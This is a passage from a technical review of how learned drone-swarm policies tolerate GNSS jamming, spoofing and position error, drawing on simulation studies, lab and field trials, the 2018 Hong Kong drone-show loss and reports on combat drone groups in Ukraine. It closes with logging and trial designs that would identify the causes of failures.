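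One version of the policy was trained with exact drone positions, and a second with random errors in positions and signal strength. The third method is a hand-written geometric rule. The first column gives the distance within which 95% of position errors fall. The study treats 1 metre as typical for GPS with ground-based corrections, 3 metres for ordinary GPS and 20 metres for eLoran.

| Position error (95%) | Trained on exact positions | Trained with random errors | Geometric rule |
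|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32.3 s | 31.6 s | 39.0 s |
| 1 m | 36.2 s | 32.4 s | 39.4 s |
| 3 m | 36.5 s | 32.7 s | 39.9 s |
| 20 m | 55.0 s | 41.4 s | 41.5 s |

With a position error of 20 metres, the policy trained on exact positions was 70% slower than with no error. False drone positions also make it harder to calculate where the phone is, but the geometric rule was subject to the same problem and took only 2.5 seconds longer. Most of the policy's extra 22.7 seconds therefore probably came from poor choices of direction.

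Even a 1-metre error made the policy almost 4 seconds slower, which suggests that it depended on exact coordinates. The drones' starting place and the phone's location never changed in training, so the policy may have partly memorised a route.

Lee and Seo drew a new error for each drone every second from a distribution with an average of zero. The test therefore leaves out drift, jumps, gaps and any error the drones share. It also has no collision avoidance, so it can't show whether the drones would have hit each other. Each learned policy comes from a single training run.

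In *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested PhyGAIL, a policy that reconnects a group of drones when losing many of them splits its radio network. The policy trained on groups of 20 and then controlled groups of up to 500 without further training. The researchers also added random error to every position the policy observed, with a standard deviation of up to 10 metres. In groups of 100 to 500 drones, the average time to reconnect rose from 17.94 to 21.30 seconds, and the share of groups that reconnected fell from 100% to 99.8%.

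The task tolerates errors of 10 metres well because drones can communicate when they are up to 120 metres apart. The same error is large for collision avoidance, since the simulation counts a collision when two drones come within 10 metres of each other. Lin, Yang and colleagues report collision results only for simulations without noise.

They also delayed the data from neighbours by up to half a second, which made almost no difference. They don't describe any tests with drift, lasting offsets, jumps or gaps.

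PhyGAIL also depends on a shared reference point, the virtual centre, which every drone has before the group splits. Without it, the share of 500-drone groups that reconnected fell by 64 percentage points. The noise test also disturbed this point, but only by the same 10 metres. If the drones' odometry had drifted over several kilometres of flight, their estimates of its location could differ by much more.

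*SPIN* (Fan and Han, 2026) combines a small pre-trained network with a mathematical method for making neighbouring drones' decisions consistent. The paper compares this approach with two hand-written methods and with MAPPO, a standard multi-agent reinforcement learning method. Ten simulated drones followed a moving target or divided themselves among several goals in an arena 100 units wide. One test added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 4 units, and another removed up to 60% of the coordinates.

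Fan and Han conclude that SPIN's behaviour stays coherent, but they present the results only as curves. The comparison has two weaknesses. They added noise to the other methods' observations, but in SPIN they added it to a later signal that already combines the target's direction with the push away from neighbours. They also report each method's loss relative to its own score without noise, so a method that starts with a poor score has less room to get worse. With several goals and no noise, MAPPO's drones ended an average of 15.1 units from their goals, compared with 6.7 for SPIN's.

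The missing coordinates resemble short gaps, but the study includes no drifting or lasting position errors. Its simulator also pushes overlapping drones apart automatically. Fan and Han say the study doesn't validate collision safety.

### When the laboratory supplies the positions

Flights with real drones can hide the same problem if outside equipment supplies their positions. In *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, So and colleagues (2026) flew teams of three to six small drones that carried a load on cables. Each drone had a copy of the same learned policy, which used only local observations. But a central computer estimated the state of the whole system and sent each policy its part of that estimate, a setup the researchers call emulated decentralised execution.

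The flights are good evidence that the policy can coordinate. Every team delivered its load except one team of six, which stopped half a metre short. The flights provide little evidence about navigation, because one computer supplied all the positions, so the drones' axes couldn't differ in origin or direction.

The drones flew 20 centimetres apart, and the training simulator treated anything below 18 centimetres as unsafe. If each drone had navigated by its own odometry with a drift of 1%, two neighbours could have misjudged their separation by 4 centimetres over the 2 metres the load travelled, twice the margin.

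In simulation, the policy was sensitive to errors of this size in another sensor. Without extra disturbances, 76.2% of the drones in teams of five stayed within all safety limits. This fell to 71.4% when the distances to obstacles had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, and to 52.6% at 4.5 centimetres. Losing 5% of the messages between drones reduced the share to 61.4%. Training had included random position errors of up to 5%, but the researchers didn't test drones whose positions drifted apart.

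A drone can carry its own computer and still rely on outside equipment for its position. In *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025), a learned controller for a single drone ran alongside an onboard flight computer, but twelve cameras around the room measured the drone's position and attitude and sent them over Wi-Fi 200 times a second. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy instead ran on a separate computer, while the drone estimated its own state from inertial sensors, a rangefinder and a small camera that tracks movement over the ground.

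A laboratory could keep using its cameras to measure the true positions while giving each policy only its own drone's estimate. Comparing the estimates with the true positions would show how much navigation error the policy can tolerate.

### Training on the estimator's own errors

The most obvious remedy is to train the policy on the errors the drones will meet. In Lee and Seo's study, training with random errors cut search time at the 20-metre error level from 55.0 to 41.4 seconds, with no loss when positions were exact. But designers have to know the kind and size of the errors in advance. Lee and Seo used the same kind of random error in training and testing, and the training errors covered the range used in the test, so the result doesn't show whether the policy would also work when position errors drift.

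Engineers can record real navigation errors by flying the drones with an accurate reference and subtracting the reference from the estimate. Replaying these errors in simulation preserves slow drift, jumps and gaps. But each recording comes from one flight, and odometry drifts differently when the drone turns more sharply or flies over different ground. If the policy learns to fly another way, the recorded errors no longer match its movements.

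Running the real estimator inside the simulator avoids this mismatch but takes a lot of computing. Some policies need hundreds of millions of training steps. If the estimator took 10 milliseconds per step, 500 million steps would occupy one processor for 58 days, not including the time to produce the camera images.

As with spoofing, the policy can't learn from training which way a position is wrong, so it can only learn to keep a larger distance. If the reported separation may be wrong by 40 metres and the drones must stay 5 metres apart, they have to keep a reported separation of at least 45 metres.

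### Telling the policy how uncertain its position is

A policy could widen the formation only when necessary if it also received the estimator's uncertainty. For two drones with independent uncertainties $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ along the same direction, the uncertainty of their separation is

$$\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

If two drones' positions are each uncertain by 20 metres, the formula gives a combined uncertainty of 28 metres. It overstates the uncertainty when the two positions share errors. For two GNSS receivers that are each uncertain by 3 metres, it gives 4.2 metres, even if most of the error cancels. A group using the formula would spread out unnecessarily while GNSS was working, so the drones also need to know which source each position comes from.

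Understating the uncertainty of a position estimate is more dangerous than overstating it. An estimator that has accepted a false map match may report a small uncertainty, and the policy then moves the drones closer together while the position estimate is wrong. Unless training includes such cases, the policy will learn to trust the reported uncertainty completely. None of the studies described here gave its policy an uncertainty estimate of this kind.

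### Flying directly from images

Some policies don't use a position estimate. The drone in *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) receives a picture taken from its destination and flies there using only camera images and its own last commands, so it has no estimated coordinates that could drift or jump.

Training such a policy takes more work. First, a teacher policy learns to fly from exact simulated states. A second network then learns to extract useful information from images, imitates the teacher, and improves by trial and error. The operator also needs a picture of the destination rather than a coordinate 50 kilometres away.

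The image policy in *Crazyflow* (2026) took about 14 minutes to train, or under an hour and a half including a 3D reconstruction of the flight space. The drone reached ten goals in a row in that same space, so the test doesn't show how the policy performs in unfamiliar ones. The drone was also too small to run the network, so it sent its images to a workstation by radio, and jamming could cut that link.

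An image-based policy can still need odometry. *GRaD-Nav* (2025) describes one that requires a reliable speed estimate, usually from visual-inertial odometry, and says this odometry can be inconsistent in practice.

Each of the three studies flew only one drone. In a group, a drone without coordinates has no position to broadcast, so its neighbours must detect it with their own sensors.

### Groups that see each other

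When a drone measures a neighbour directly, it gets $p_i-p_j$ without either drone's offset, so drift in their reported positions no longer affects the spacing. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) applied this principle in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, flying five drones indoors and outdoors without GNSS or radio messages. The leader had a stored list of waypoints and a conventional route planner. The other four ran a learned policy without being given the destination or the leader's identity.

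Each follower scans its surroundings with lidar and recognises other drones by reflective tape on their bodies. The policy receives the follower's speed and attitude, the relative positions and speeds of up to six neighbours, and a coarse map of nearby obstacles. A marker shows whether each neighbour's data are present. The reward encourages the followers to stay in a group while keeping a distance from one another, so they follow the leader without identifying it.

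The researchers left the drone's own position out of the policy's input, although lidar-based odometry provided it, to stop the policy from memorising places on the training map. This also means that the followers don't need to share a coordinate origin, and a jump in one drone's reported position doesn't spread to the others.

Training included random errors of 2 centimetres in relative position, blocked views, the sensor's limited field of view and delays of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds based on the real hardware. In simulation, the group reached its goal without a collision in 97% of flights between pillars at least 5 metres apart and in 72% of flights through a detailed forest. The best of three other methods, given the same lidar data, succeeded in 82% and 31% of these flights, respectively. The real drones flew once at each of five sites without a collision, and the closest pair was on average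 1.3 to 1.6 metres apart.

Direct sensing also has limits. The lidar detected other drones reliably only within about 10 metres, so it wouldn't help A and B at a spacing of 20. Its view extends only from 7 degrees below the horizontal to 52 degrees above, so drones at different heights can drop out of view. When training left out the rewards for steady flight at the leader's height, success in simulation fell to 11% or less. Success was also low for larger groups, at 46% for ten followers between the closely spaced pillars, partly because a group that size was almost as wide as the gaps.

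The group still depends on the leader's position estimate. If the leader's odometry is off by 20 metres at the last waypoint, the whole group ends up 20 metres from the goal, even though it has kept formation.

Cameras can replace the lidar, but they depend on light and need several lenses to cover every direction. Inter-drone ranging works in the dark and usually reaches farther, but a single distance measurement doesn't give direction. A state estimator can combine these measurements with odometry and pass corrected coordinates to an existing policy, which avoids retraining it on a new kind of input. The coordinates may still contain new errors, for example when a drone moves out of radio range and its position estimate starts to drift again.

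Few groups have flown with learned coordination and without GNSS. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Decision-Making for Cooperative UAVs* (2025) reports on a team that mapped buildings and made synchronised deliveries indoors at NATO's SAPIENCE drone competition. The table compares this team with the lidar group and two earlier systems that Choi, Ko and colleagues describe.

| Group | Drones | How they located themselves or each other | How they coordinated |
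|---|---|---|---|
| Choi, Ko and colleagues | 5 | onboard lidar | learned followers, planned leader |
| SAPIENCE team | several | onboard lidar and maps | learned guidance, central neural network assigning tasks |
| PACNav, in forests | 4 | ultraviolet sensing of neighbours | hand-written rules |
| Visual projection field, indoors | 6 | motion-capture system in the room | hand-written rules |

The SAPIENCE team had to combine depth images with inertial data to correct altitude drift, a problem it says simulations seldom reveal. Its system also depends on communication to assign tasks centrally, unlike the lidar group's.

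## What has been tested outside simulation?

There appears to be no published test in which a group of drones controlled by a learned policy flew through live jamming or spoofing. The tests with the most realistic interference used simpler drones, and accidents and combat leave few public records.

| Setting | Example | What is real | Learned policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | delivery drones of Zongo and colleagues | nothing | yes |
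| Autopilot code in a simulated world | Park and Yoo's eight drones | flight software | no |
| Recorded flights | map matching on a 36-kilometre flight | sensor data | no |
| Live interference | one aircraft at Jammertest in 2025 | aircraft and radio signals | no |
| Accident | Hong Kong drone show in 2018 | everything | no, preset choreography |
| Combat | drone groups in Ukraine | everything | unknown |

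Running real autopilot code can expose faults that a simplified model would miss. In Park and Yoo's spoofing runs, for example, ArduPilot's alarms never went off. Recorded flights add real camera images and vibration, but the aircraft in a recording can't react to a new position estimate. If the software places the aircraft 50 metres too far east, a real autopilot would turn west and the camera would film different ground, but the recording continues along the original path.

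### A flight through live interference

In *GNSS-Denied Architecture for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Train García, de Frutos Carro and colleagues (2026) report a drone flight at Jammertest 2025, an open-air trial in Norway. Most of them work for UAV Navigation, the Spanish company that makes the drone's autopilot. The drone was electric, weighed 10 kilograms, took off vertically and flew at 15 to 30 metres per second. Its navigation system used a satellite receiver, inertial sensors, magnetometers, air-data sensors and a camera.

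The system used the camera for visual odometry and for template matching, which compares the current view with geotagged images from an earlier flight over the same area.

The test began with five minutes of jamming, followed by false GPS and Galileo signals while jamming continued on other frequencies. The false signals gave a fixed position with an altitude of 570 metres and almost no speed. The autopilot raised a spoofing warning and stopped using the satellite position, and the aircraft followed its planned route for the rest of the flight.

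A fixed false position is fairly easy to recognise when the aircraft is moving, so a slowly growing offset would have been a harder test. Template matching also requires an earlier flight over the area with working GNSS, at half to twice the current height above ground, so a drone on a one-way flight over new territory can't use it.

The paper gives no position error for this flight. Its evidence is a picture of the ground-station display, which shows the satellite, visual and combined positions separately. Measuring the error would have required a reference that the interference couldn't affect.

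The errors with and without absolute position fixes were measured on recorded flights. Over 36 kilometres, inertial navigation alone had an error of about 1.4 kilometres (4% of the distance flown), and visual odometry had an error of about 360 metres (1%). With map matching, the error was about 31 metres. On a 187-kilometre flight, visual odometry combined with terrain-referenced navigation had an average error of 239 metres.

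Train García and colleagues conclude that the system can keep drift below 0.1% of the distance travelled, but 239 metres is nearly 0.13% of 187 kilometres. A percentage is also a poor measure here because fixes stop the error from accumulating, so a longer flight lowers the percentage. The system tested at Jammertest included neither map matching nor terrain-referenced navigation, so the flight doesn't show how the autopilot would combine them with its other sensors during an attack.

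Field tests have shown that spoofing can capture a drone. Kerns and colleagues (2014) reported in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* that false signals made a hovering helicopter drone descend until a safety pilot took over. Sathaye and colleagues (2022) later studied takeovers of commercial drones. Both teams worked with single drones and conventional autopilots.

Zongo and colleagues cite success rates of 5 to 40% for spoofing in field demonstrations. Such rates depend heavily on whether success means capturing the receiver, shifting the position estimate or steering the drone to a chosen place.

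### The Hong Kong drone show

In October 2018, a light show over Hong Kong's Victoria Harbour lost 46 of its 100 drones. Yao and colleagues cite it as a case of GPS jamming causing drones to crash. The South China Morning Post's *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming* supports the count of lost drones and puts the damage at HK$1 million (about US$127,500) or more.

Anthony Lau, executive director of the Hong Kong Tourism Board, which organised the event, said police had ruled out hacking and concluded that someone had jammed the GPS signal, according to the South China Morning Post's *Drone display at Hong Kong Wine & Dine Festival cancelled*.

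Accounts differ on how the drones came down. Lau said the drones had technology to return them to their starting point, but many dropped out of the air. Rex Ngan, founder of a local drone association, said they landed on the water when they detected a signal interruption. Losing satellite positions shouldn't by itself make a drone fall. It is much more likely to trigger an automatic landing, which destroys the drone if it is over a harbour. Returning to the starting point normally requires a position, so jamming could have disabled that function too.

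Anthony Lai, a computer security researcher, asked why jamming would affect only about 40 drones, the number first reported, and suggested that the drones might have interfered with each other's radios. Jamming can explain the loss of only some drones, because its strength at each receiver depends on distance and on how the drone's body shields the antenna. According to the news site Coconuts, the show had worked on the two previous evenings, which makes a basic radio fault somewhat less likely but doesn't rule it out.

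Natural causes can produce similar symptoms. In 2024, organisers cancelled another Hong Kong drone show because of serious GPS interference. The South China Morning Post reported that they first called it a technical issue and then blamed a disturbance in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere. The RNT Foundation (RNTF), a campaign group, mentions a further show in which about a third of more than 1,300 drones couldn't keep their places.

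The drones in 2018 flew a preset choreography, so their loss is weak evidence that one drone's false position can mislead others. Separate receiver failures in 46 drones could have caused the same loss.

### Drone groups in Ukraine

The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes the best-documented system for coordinating drones in combat. To Vima's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* article from September 2025, quotes a Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the system more than a hundred times. He typically flies three drones together and says others have flown up to eight. An operator sets the task and the area, and the drones divide parts of the work among themselves. A mission takes three people instead of nine.

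Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, says the company has tested up to 25 drones together. Resilience Media reports more than 300 missions a day and says Swarmer's software works without GNSS, but doesn't explain how. It is also unclear how many of these missions involve several drones.

The officer said that at one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. This failure had nothing to do with satellites, but an operator could mistake the resulting loss of messages for jamming.

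Bob Tollast, a researcher at the British think tank RUSI, told the *Wall Street Journal* that these operations fall short of what many would call a full swarm. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) argues that neither side has achieved autonomous coordination at scale. Russia's large Shahed raids mostly follow assigned routes, which can look like autonomous coordination from the ground when they are synchronised. There is no public evidence that hundreds of the drones redistribute tasks in flight.

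Ukraine also flies cargo drones in groups. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and the system calculates routes that keep the drones apart. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The increase is evidence that the system is useful, but not that it navigates accurately, because deliveries could have risen simply because one operator can now handle more drones.

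The ministry says that flying without GPS makes the drones invulnerable to electronic warfare, and that they keep their bearings through secure communications. If they need a radio link to navigate, jamming that link could still affect them. Planned routes also prevent collisions only if each drone stays close to its own route, and the errors that build up in dead reckoning would gradually reduce the safety margin between drones.

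Most public information about Russia's V2U attack drone comes from Russia's opponent, Ukraine. Ukrainian military intelligence examined the hardware and found a single GPS module, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). The agency took this as a sign that Russia is relying less on satellites, and assumes that the drone matches camera images to stored photographs. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) adds that a downward-facing lidar might also allow terrain matching. The hardware indicates what the drone could do, but examining it doesn't establish how well the navigation software works.

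Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence technology adviser, reported seven V2U drones circling together over a village on 24 May 2025. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, he also believes coloured wing markings let the drones recognise each other. If so, they may use cameras to measure some of their relative positions, much as Choi, Ko and colleagues' drones did with lidar and reflective tape. But the seven drones could also have been following preset paths.

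| Drones | Group size | Coordination | Without GNSS | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer | usually 3, up to 8; 25 in tests | drones divide tasks | reportedly works, method unpublished | user and company |
| Ukrainian cargo drones | unpublished | calculated routes | flies, method unpublished | defence ministry |
| V2U | 7 reported together | unknown | probably map matching | Ukrainian intelligence and Beskrestnov |
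| Shahed-type drones | hundreds per raid | mostly assigned routes | some reportedly use stored images | Ukrainian observers |

Public accounts don't establish whether any of these groups uses a learned policy to coordinate. Companies and journalists use "AI" to describe object recognition, route planning and task assignment, but programmers can write the last two without machine learning. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* finds that drones with machine learning still need general guidance from an operator, and usually some communication.

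### Why combat losses rarely reveal the cause

Suppose one of three drones crashes 2 kilometres from its destination. Its receiver may have reported a false position, its estimator may have accepted a wrong map match, or its policy may have chosen a bad action from correct data. The radio link may also have failed, leaving the drone to steer by a neighbour's old position. Any of these four failures could cause a crash in the same place, so the location of the wreck may not be enough to identify the cause.

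Interference often blocks satellite signals and radio links at the same time, so the operator may lose the drone's data just as the failure begins. The wreck usually lies where only the other side can collect it. Drones that return bring their logs back, so the surviving records overrepresent flights in which navigation worked.

Yao and colleagues note that when spoofing one drone in a group causes a different drone to crash, the spoofed drone is hard to identify as the source of the problem. The crashed drone's receiver log would look normal, so investigators would need the log of the spoofed drone, which may have flown on undamaged.

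### Logs and trials that would separate the causes

To find where a failure began, engineers need records from every stage between the antenna and the motors, on every drone in the group.

| Stage | What to record | Sign of a failure at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | signal strengths, pseudoranges, reported position and time | the reported position departs from the true one |
| State estimator | position from each source, innovations, rejected measurements | the estimate goes wrong although a good source was available |
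| Radio link | numbered messages, as sent and as received | messages are missing or late |
| Policy | full observation and chosen action | the observation is correct but the action is unsafe |
| Flight controller | motor commands and measured motion | the drone doesn't carry out the action |

The true position has to come from equipment that doesn't use satellites, such as cameras on the ground or a laser tracker. The logs also need a common time that spoofing can't change. Each drone can timestamp its log with its free-running clock, and the differences between clocks can be measured with round-trip messages before and after the flight.

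Several stages may contribute to one crash. Engineers can test whether the policy contributed by rerunning it on the recorded observation with the true positions in place of the false ones. If it now chooses a safe action, the false positions explain the unsafe one. If it still chooses an unsafe action, the policy has a fault of its own. This test works only for a single decision. Longer sequences need a simulator, because a different action would have changed what followed.

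A controlled trial can separate navigation failures from radio failures by flying the same route under four conditions: everything working, false positions only, an interrupted radio link only, and both problems together. Comparing the fourth condition with the others would show whether the two problems make each other worse. Repeating the flights with hand-written rules would show how much the learned policy matters. The false positions should include both an offset shared by all the drones and an offset on just one, because the two affect a formation very differently.

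Most of these flights don't need radio interference. Engineers can add recorded position errors in software, between the receiver and the estimator, and use the authorised test range only to check the receiver itself.

Drones can also fly at different heights while their policies assume they share one height, and the masts can exist only on the stored map, so that a "collision" damages nothing. This works for policies that steer by reported coordinates, but a camera or lidar would show that the heights differ and the masts are missing.

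The number of flights matters as much as the equipment. If $n$ independent flights pass without a collision, the true collision rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

Choi, Ko and colleagues made five flights with real drones. Five flights without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. That upper limit falls to about 5% after 60 flights without a failure and 1% after 300. The flights should also take place on different days and over different ground, because 60 flights over one field on a calm afternoon would mostly repeat the same test.
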